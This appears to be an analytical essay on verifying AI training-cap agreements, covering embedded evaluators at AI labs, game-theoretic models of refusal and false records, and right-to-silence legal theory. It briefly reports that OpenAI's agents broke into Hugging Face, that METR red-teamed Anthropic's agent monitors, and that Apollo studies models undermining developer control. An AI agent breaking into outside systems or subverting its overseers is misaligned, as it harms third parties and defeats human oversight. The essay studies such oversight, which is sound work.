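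Most of this technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of work, but they add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely more on inspectors entering buildings, which is likely to expose more secrets.

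### Getting information from people

Whistleblower programs need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues rate them as closer to ready than the technical layers. They can also protect trade secrets well if staff report privately and only about violations. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If fifty people know about an illegal run and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If ten people know, the chance is 18%.

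Interviews have a similar weakness, since accomplices may lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centers without asking permission, so no one has to interpret a refusal, but their findings are harder for other countries to check.

A vetted auditor can investigate in more depth. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. Banking, nuclear power and meat production already use on-site inspectors. This arrangement lets the developer keep sensitive files in the building, but evaluators are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to their work.

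The paper suggests that developers can reduce this risk by supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated projects and restricting what they take off-site. Developers can also vet evaluators and require a cooling-off period after the assessment. These measures protect weights better than they protect methods, because an evaluator can remember a method.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried confidential inspection at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that these investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the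 relevant infrastructure data.

### What followed the September pledges

In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture. Other evaluators had argued against such business ties in an open letter.

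According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals, and sought significant control over what the evaluators published. People familiar with the talks said the options included having staff watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

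On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on-site reviewing OpenAI's tests of its models' behavior (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

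ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may see checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure workplace, dispute resolution and cooling-off periods.

The evaluators' access is much narrower than an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property and choose which employees Apollo talks to. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages.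 OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They don't check compliance with a training cap either. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day verify limits on the pace of development, but these agreements can't show how well that would work.

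OpenAI's agreement to show some of its source code and training data to small, vetted teams offers some evidence about secrecy costs. These records are among the most damaging to show a rival state. OpenAI evidently expects to gain more than it loses by sharing them, perhaps because the summer's incidents had put it under pressure. But it chose the teams and agreed on what they would see, so it could leave out its most valuable secrets. A verifier that chose what to inspect would probably meet more resistance.

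OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo negotiated the right to explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, which would be useful in any inspection. Apollo also needs a formal statement from OpenAI before it publishes what employees have told it, unless it can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to give the statement, Apollo can tell readers so. Readers can therefore see when OpenAI has withheld something, but they still have to judge whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer give evaluators a specific reason whenever it denies a request, which would make that judgment easier.

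Evaluators could also reduce the amount of secret information they need by asking narrower questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes designing an assessment to confirm or disprove particular claims by the developer. An auditor checking the claim that a run used 20 trillion tokens wouldn't have to read about the company's next model.

### How much fewer leaks help

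In the earlier example with evenly spread secrecy costs, lowering the highest cost had little effect until it dropped below 36. Suppose compliant developers would lose anything from 0 to 500 if their records leaked. If better technology cuts the chance of a leak from 20% to 8%, the highest secrecy cost falls from 100 to 40, but suspicion after a refusal rises only from 11% to 15%. If the chance of a leak falls to 7%, the highest cost is 35, and every compliant developer discloses.

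A developer decides whether to disclose based on its own estimate of the chance of a leak. Even if engineers reduce the real chance to 1%, developers who still believe it is 20% will refuse as often as before.

A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when the developer had reason to think the inspection was safe. Suppose forty-five compliant developers and ten violators refuse to open their logs, so 18% of those refusing are violators. The verifier then offers all of them a confidential test, which the violators also refuse. If 80% of the compliant developers trust the technology and accept, nine still refuse, and the probability that a developer who refused both offers is a violator rises to 10/19, or 53%. If only 20% trust it and accept, thirty-six still refuse, and the probability rises only to 22%.

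The verifier should therefore find out why a developer distrusts the test. A developer that already runs its best model on rented computers, protected by the same chip feature, would have trouble arguing that the feature is unsafe. One that would have to use a rival country's chips has a better argument. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programs and having outsiders try to break the proposed systems. The results would help developers judge the technology and help the verifier assess their objections.

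A verifier could also let the developer choose between several methods or propose its own. A developer worried about a flaw in the chips might accept a re-run on a cluster that it helps to guard. If a developer rejects every method and suggests no alternative, there are fewer innocent explanations for its refusal. The verifier would have to make sure, though, that a violator would fail any alternative method.

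### False alarms

An inspection that protects secrets may still lead to a false accusation against a developer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who says it is very difficult to learn much from test results outside the specific settings of the test. A rule about how a model behaves could therefore produce more false alarms than a rule about chip-hours. A chip-hour rule can also produce them, because an honest run that wasted a lot of electricity could look like a larger one.

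Suppose an inspection wrongly flags a compliant developer with probability e, and the developer then suffers the full sanction. Disclosing now costs:

c + eS

If everyone refuses, suspicion stays at π and refusing costs πS. The limits from the two-type model with a common secrecy cost become:

Universal refusal: c ≥ (π − e)S

Full disclosure by compliant developers: c ≤ (1 − e)S

With a prior of 10%, a sanction of 100 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, universal refusal can persist once secrets are worth 5, instead of 10. Where costs are spread evenly, the verifier also has to bring the highest one down further before every compliant developer discloses:

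| False-alarm rate, e | Common secrecy cost at which universal refusal is possible | Evenly spread costs: the maximum must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 36 |
| 1% | 9 | 34 |
| 2% | 8 | 32 |
| 5% | 5 | 26 |
| 10% | 0 | no maximum is low enough |

When the false-alarm rate is as high as the prior, every developer can refuse, even if none has secrets. A compliant developer that disclosed would have a 10% chance of the full sanction, which equals the suspicion it would face by refusing.

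A heavier sanction doesn't solve this, because it increases the harm from a false alarm as well as the penalty for refusing. If secrets are worth 20, a sanction above 200 rules out universal refusal when there are no false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate the sanction has to be above 400, and at 10% no sanction is large enough.

Confidential methods can reduce the secrecy cost and still fail to persuade developers to disclose. Suppose an inspector who reads the logs makes no mistakes but exposes secrets worth 20. A sealed test exposes secrets worth only 4, but it wrongly flags 7% of compliant developers because nobody can look at the details and explain an odd result. If a flagged developer loses 100, a compliant developer's expected loss from disclosing is 4 + 7 = 11, so everyone may still refuse. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, the expected loss would be 9 and compliant developers would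 disclose.

False alarms can also cancel the gain from fewer leaks. In the example where every compliant developer disclosed when the chance of a leak was 7%, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean that seventy-one of the ninety could keep refusing. The probability that a refusing developer was noncompliant would then be only 12%.

The simplest remedy is to respond to a flag with a closer inspection. Suppose a developer that fails the test gets a second inspection, which exposes secrets worth 40 and also has a 5% error rate. If the errors are independent, only one compliant developer in 400 fails both. The expected cost of false alarms drops from 5 to 2.25, made up of 2 for the extra exposure and 0.25 for the remaining risk of a sanction. A second inspection helps much less if the same faulty sensor would cause errors in both.

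A verifier can't deal with false alarms by ignoring flags. Suppose ninety compliant developers disclose and all ten violators refuse. A 5% error rate would then flag four or five developers, all of them compliant. But if the verifier dismissed the flags for that reason, violators could safely disclose too.

### Can noise increase disclosure?

False alarms make a compliant developer less willing to disclose, but in a stock market, noise can make firms more willing. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, study firms that pay to disclose their value to investors, who see it with some random error. When the cost is low enough, every firm discloses. Without the error, any positive cost would keep some firms silent.

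The effect comes from firms with mediocre news. Suppose firm values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and investors expect every firm worth −1 or more to disclose. Silent firms are then worth about −1.53 on average. If investors read disclosures perfectly, a firm worth −1 gets a price of −1 by disclosing, about 0.53 more than it would get by staying silent. If disclosures are so noisy that investors learn almost nothing from their content, they value every disclosing firm at about 0.29, the average for the group. The firm worth −1 then gains about 1.81 by disclosing, so it will disclose even at a much higher cost.

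If the cost and the typical error are both one standard deviation, the only equilibrium is one in which every firm discloses. Without the error, the same cost would keep about two-thirds of firms silent. However large the error is, full disclosure is never guaranteed when the cost exceeds about 1.6 standard deviations. When the cost is too high to guarantee full disclosure, Bertomeu and colleagues find two equilibria. In one, firms disclose less as costs rise, as in the older models. In the other, they disclose more, because they accept the higher cost only if silence is judged very harshly.

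The paper shows that noise can also produce full disclosure when values have an upper and a lower limit instead of following a bell curve, though no firm discloses once the cost is high enough.

Noise is unlikely to help with a training cap. Some firms gain from noise because investors confuse them with better firms, but under a cap no developer ranks above a compliant one, so errors can only make a compliant developer look worse. Investors also adjust the price for the noise they expect, whereas a verifier that imposes a fixed sanction on everyone it flags punishes compliant developers whenever it flags them by mistake.

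The theory could apply to rules that developers satisfy to different degrees. If embedded evaluators graded safety practices from poor to excellent, a mediocre developer might welcome a vague assessment that left readers unsure how good its practices were. More developers would then agree to an assessment, but readers might not learn more. In the paper, full disclosure means that every firm reports, but investors still don't know exactly what each one is worth.

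Under a simple cap, only violators can gain from being misclassified. An inaccurate inspection might pass them as compliant, and that chance could encourage them to hand over their records.

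## When violators submit records instead of refusing

In the analysis so far, every violator refuses to submit records because genuine ones would reveal the violation. A violator could instead submit false records, or true but incomplete ones, and hope inspectors accept them. This becomes more tempting as the consequences of refusing get worse.

### The price of a false record

Suppose inspectors detect false records with probability d, and a developer caught submitting them pays an extra penalty, F, on top of the sanction, S. A violator that submits false records expects to lose d(S + F). One that refuses loses μS, where μ is the verifier's suspicion after a refusal. Leaving aside any secrets it exposes, the violator submits when:

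d(S + F) < μS

Suppose the sanction is 100 and the extra penalty for being caught with false records is 50. In the partial pooling case where secrecy costs run up to 50, suspicion after a refusal is 13.1%, so a violator who refuses faces an expected penalty of 13.1. Inspectors can then deter false records by catching about 9% of them. If the verifier treats a refusal as proof of a violation, the penalty for refusing rises to 100, and inspectors have to catch 67% of false records to deter them.

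| Suspicion after a refusal, μ | Detection rate needed if F = 0 | If F = 50 | If F = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1% | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 67% | 20% |

Verifiers therefore need better ways to authenticate records before they treat refusal more harshly. If a verifier announces that it will presume guilt from refusal before its inspectors can reliably tell genuine logs from false ones, violators will submit false logs instead of refusing.

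A very large penalty for false records could make up for a low detection rate, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Inspectors may also mistake genuine records for false ones, and a compliant developer would then pay the extra penalty too. If they make this mistake 5% of the time, a compliant developer that discloses its records loses 7.5 on average when F is 50 and 25 when F is 400, not counting the value of the secrets it reveals.

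However severely the verifier treats refusals, a violator's expected loss can't exceed d(S + F), because it can always submit false records. Suppose inspectors catch 20% of them, so that submitting costs 30, and the verifier fixes the total loss from refusing in advance. With ten violators, ninety compliant developers and secrecy costs spread evenly from 0 to 50, the results are:

| Loss from refusing | Compliant developers disclosing | Compliant developers refusing | Violators refusing | Violators submitting false records |
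|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36 | 54 | 10 | 0 |
| 29 | 52 | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 72 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When refusal brings a loss of 29, the verifier can clear fifty-two developers with confidence and knows that all the violators are among the other forty-eight. At 40, everyone who refuses is compliant, so the penalty for refusing falls only on compliant developers. At 100, nobody refuses, and inspectors catch two violators on average while eight pass. A violator expects to lose about 30 in each of the last three rows, so the harsher rules barely add to deterrence. They make more of the compliant developers disclose, but passing inspection no longer proves compliance.

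False records can also stop the unraveling. In an earlier example, a fixed penalty of 9 for refusing was enough to make every compliant developer disclose. If 20% of false records are detected, however, the process stalls once the overall penalty for refusing reaches 30. A few violators then switch to false records, which keeps suspicion of the remaining refusers from rising, and 36 compliant developers continue to refuse.

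Compliant developers that disclose also suffer. Suppose the verifier treats refusal as proof of a violation, all hundred developers submit records, and inspectors catch three of the ten violators. Seven of the ninety-seven developers that pass are violators. A compliant developer has given up its secrets, and the verifier still assigns a 7% chance that it is a violator. If the verifier acts on its doubts, the developer loses another 7.

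### Does a right to silence help the innocent?

Legal scholars have argued about the same kind of harm in police interrogations. Juries in American criminal trials may not treat a suspect's silence as evidence of guilt. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected in the 1820s that such a rule helps only the guilty, because an innocent person wants to speak. Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, replied that innocent people benefit from the rule even if they never use it. Without it, guilty suspects would lie, and juries would have less reason to believe a true story that nobody can corroborate.

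Their model has a suspect and an honest witness who met the suspect once. The witness may be unsure whether they met at the scene of the crime or somewhere innocent, such as a bus stop. An innocent suspect who was at the bus stop can say so without risking contradiction by the witness. A guilty suspect who wants to lie has to name an innocent place without knowing which one the witness has in mind, and a wrong guess exposes the lie.

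If the other evidence is weak, the jury acquits anyone whose story fits the witness's account, and the right to silence helps only the guilty, as Bentham said. If the other evidence is very strong, a suspect who stayed silent would be convicted anyway, so the right makes no difference.

The right to silence protects innocent people when the evidence is of intermediate strength. Without it, guilty suspects lie. The jury knows this, so it sometimes convicts an innocent suspect who truthfully says he was at the bus stop. When suspects have the right, the guilty do better by staying silent, since the evidence alone may not convict them. Only innocent suspects then give an account, so the jury can believe it.

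Seidmann and Stein compare this to Akerlof's market for used cars, except that an innocent suspect can't withdraw a true statement. The right to silence in effect gives guilty suspects an incentive to withdraw false ones. They argue that heavier penalties for lying would be a poor substitute, because the penalty would have to exceed the punishment for the crime itself, and by even more if most liars escape. Similarly, in the inequality above, F has to be larger than S when refusal counts as proof and inspectors catch fewer than half of false records.

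The right to silence also lets more guilty people go free, and whether its benefits outweigh this harm depends on the version of the model. If the jury weighs wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals as society does, the right makes society worse off. But in a version with both serious and minor offenses, the right can help. Serious offenders stay silent, so the jury can believe people who confess to something minor. Without the right, serious offenders would copy any minor confession that juries believed. Juries might then believe no minor confession, and both kinds of offender might deny everything. A developer that had broken a training cap might similarly be tempted to admit only to careless record-keeping.

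In a later formal version, *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005), Seidmann finds that the right can reduce wrongful convictions of suspects who tell the police the truth, and that it may lower the overall conviction rate without changing how many people confess. He reports that the best available data are consistent with his model and contradict competing models.

### What suspects actually do

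Stephanos Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, thought the theory had little to do with real interrogations. In *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty* (Bibas, 2003), he points out that 80–90% of American suspects talk to the police despite their right to silence. About 46% deny guilt, almost four times as many as stay silent. If so many guilty people lie anyway, a jury has little reason to trust a suspect merely for speaking.

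Bibas also thinks it often makes sense for suspects to lie. Only about 6% of felony defendants go to trial, so most suspects care more about what the police think than about what a jury may infer. Police can draw any conclusion from silence and will investigate a silent suspect harder. A successful lie may lead them to investigate someone else, and lies are seldom discovered. In a study of 173 interrogated suspects, 79 made statements that didn't incriminate them, and the police didn't tie any of them to a demonstrably false alibi. Many lies are simple denials, which investigators can't disprove without proving the crime.

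These figures seriously undermine the claim that guilty suspects generally choose silence. They are weaker evidence about what would happen without the right to silence, because all these suspects had it. Suppose that out of a hundred suspects, 46 deny guilt, half of them truthfully, and 12 guilty suspects stay silent. If abolishing the right made all 12 lie, the share of denials that were true would fall from 50% to 40%. Innocent suspects would lose the credibility the right had given them, but that was only a small amount.

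Stein (2008) answered the critics in another article, *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*. He defended the theory on empirical and methodological grounds and argued that no other theory coherently explains the American case law. Even if he is right about the case law, that can't establish how often guilty suspects lie.

White-collar suspects are probably the most similar to AI developers. Bibas says they have particular reason to avoid silence, because an indictment alone can ruin a reputation. They tend to make a quick deal or lie, since silence invites search warrants and subpoenas, which usually turn up incriminating business records. A developer under suspicion could face much the same choice. Lying is also riskier when business records can contradict the lie, so the low detection rate for lies in ordinary interrogations may not apply to companies.

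### Later models of interrogation

*The Benefits of a Right to Silence for the Innocent* (Leshem, 2009) drops Seidmann and Stein's assumption that an innocent suspect never loses by telling the truth. An innocent person may misremember where he was or perform badly under cross-examination, so that a true account looks false. Some innocent suspects would therefore rather stay silent, and the right makes silence safer for them. It still helps innocent suspects who speak, because it leads some guilty ones to stay silent. But Leshem finds that the right makes society worse off if juries weigh errors as society does, because it forces them to ignore useful information.

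A compliant developer with disorganized logs might also refuse, even if it had no valuable secrets, because it fears inspectors could mistake accidental gaps for tampering. Large penalties for false records would increase this fear.

Other economists have come closer to supporting an adverse inference, which means treating silence as evidence of guilt. In *Custodial Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2020), a museum burns down and the only suspect is a guard. In a version with clock times, the fire alarm goes off at 10:00. If the guard left before then, he started the fire. A witness may have seen him outside, but he doesn't know when. If he says he left at 10:30 and a witness saw him outside at 10:15, the police know he lied. If the witness saw him at 9:45, they know he is guilty.

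In the most plausible equilibria of this model, only guilty suspects stay silent, so investigators are right to infer guilt from silence. Ispano and Vida still find that a legal system may do better if silence alone can't trigger a prosecution. Once a suspect has stayed silent, letting him go is a mistake, but the prospect of being let go gives guilty suspects less reason to lie, which can make decisions more accurate overall. Under a rule of this kind, English courts have been able to draw an adverse inference from silence since 1994, but they can't convict on that inference alone.

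The same reasoning supports capping the loss from refusing at about 30 in the example with a 20% detection rate. Even if the verifier strongly suspects a developer that refuses, it may be wise to limit its response so that violators keep refusing. It would have to bind itself to this limit in advance, because it would be tempted to go further after developers had refused.

In the museum model, the guilty suspects who look least suspicious are the most inclined to lie. If a guard left at five to ten, there is a good chance nobody saw him before the alarm, while a guard who left at eight has more reason to confess. By analogy, a developer that slightly exceeded a cap would be more likely to submit false records than one that used ten times the permitted computation, because a small discrepancy is harder to detect.

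Ispano and Vida also show that suspects lie less and confess more if the police may question them only when the evidence is fairly strong, because suspects can then infer from being questioned that the police have such evidence. A verifier that sent demands only after other evidence pointed to a breach could get a similar benefit, but it would miss violators who left few traces.

In later work, they favor a back-and-forth interrogation over a single question. *Designing Interrogations* (Ispano and Vida, 2024) describes one in which investigators disclose the evidence and do as well as if they could commit to a strategy in advance. In the 2020 version, the suspect first gives an account. If the evidence is weak compared with the account, investigators let him go. Otherwise a tougher interrogator takes over, and a guilty suspect can withdraw his lie and be forgiven for it, while an innocent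 one repeats his story. *Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Ispano and Vida, 2026) similarly recommends a lenient interrogator when the evidence is weak and a tough one when it is strong.

An inspector could adapt this by collecting a developer's records first, then revealing some of the evidence that conflicts with them and allowing one correction without the extra penalty. If the inspector revealed the evidence first, a violator could make its records match it.

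Models differ on whether the rule on silence matters. Lang (2005), in *The Right to Remain Silent in Roman-Type Law Doctrine*, concludes that respecting the right has no significant strategic consequences in trials under legal systems derived from Roman law.

### How far the comparison with suspects holds

Seidmann and Stein's argument is about innocent people who can't corroborate what they say. They say that someone with an unbreakable alibi loses nothing if the right to silence disappears, because no liar can copy the alibi. A compliant developer may be in the same position. If it gave the verifier fingerprints of its files during training, or agrees to let inspectors repeat part of the run, its records can be checked in a way that most suspects' stories can't.

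In Seidmann and Stein's original model, suspects have no trade secrets and innocent ones always talk, so only the guilty stay silent. In an inspection, compliant developers also stay silent if showing their records would reveal valuable secrets. Protecting every refusal from adverse inference would therefore separate compliant developers from violators less neatly than it separates innocent suspects from guilty ones in the model's intermediate case. It would leave most compliant developers with no reason to disclose.

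Seidmann and Stein would apply the right only to evidence that a guilty person could shape. They argue that a driver who refuses a breathalyzer test deserves no protection, because a guilty driver can't falsify the result. They apply the same idea to two Supreme Court cases about documents. The Court did not protect the production of tax papers in *Fisher*, where the government already knew that the papers existed and the accountants who had written them could confirm that they were genuine. It protected production in *Hubbell*, where prosecutors demanded broad categories of documents without knowing what existed, and received 13,120 pages. The prosecutors relied on Hubbell to be truthful about what he had, and he could have left documents out.

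A demand for the logs of one declared run, whose fingerprints the verifier already holds, resembles *Fisher*. A demand for "all records of large training runs" resembles *Hubbell*, because a violator could omit the illegal run and the verifier might never know. Refusing the narrow demand is better evidence of a violation, because a violator can't easily submit false records instead.

The type of proceeding matters too. American courts allow adverse inferences from silence in civil cases, and Seidmann and Stein accept this because wrongly ruling against either side does about equal harm. They note that a civil judgment without a trial can't rest on silence alone. Inspections under an AI agreement would probably look more like civil or regulatory proceedings than criminal ones. But if a sanction could close a company or start a trade war, a wrongful finding would do much more harm than in most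 civil cases, and the argument for caution would be stronger.

### Strong inferences, weak ones and none

Once violators can submit false records, the verifier has to estimate how many of them refuse. If v is the share of violators who refuse and r the share of compliant developers who do, Bayes' rule gives:

μ = πv / (πv + (1 − π)r)

For a prior of 10%, three illustrative cases are:

| Circumstances | Violators refusing, v | Compliant developers refusing, r | Suspicion after a refusal |
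|---|---|---|---|
| False records are easy to detect, and genuine ones cost little to show | 90% | 1% | 91% |
| False records are easy to detect, but genuine ones cost a lot to show | 90% | 50% | 17% |
| False records are hard to detect, and refusing is costly | 20% | 20% | 10% |

A verifier should draw a strong inference from a refusal when the developer certainly has the records, inspectors can authenticate them, and showing them would do the developer little harm, as with the chip-hours of one declared run. Even then, the verifier should make sure its detection rate matches the penalty for refusing.

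A refusal is weak evidence of a violation when inspectors could authenticate the records but a compliant developer might lose a lot by showing them, as when a rival state demands full training code. Such a refusal can justify offering a confidential test or looking for other evidence, but it can't support a finding of guilt unless that other evidence is strong.

When inspectors can't distinguish genuine records from false ones, or can't tell whether the records ever existed, the verifier should usually draw no inference from a refusal. Violators then have little reason to refuse if refusing has any downside for them. A refusal can even lower the probability of a violation below the prior, which can't happen when every violator refuses. If two of ten violators and twenty-seven of ninety compliant developers refuse, only 7% of the refusals come from violators, compared with a prior of 10%.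 The verifier also shouldn't treat records submitted under these conditions as proof of innocence, because a violator could have submitted them just as easily.
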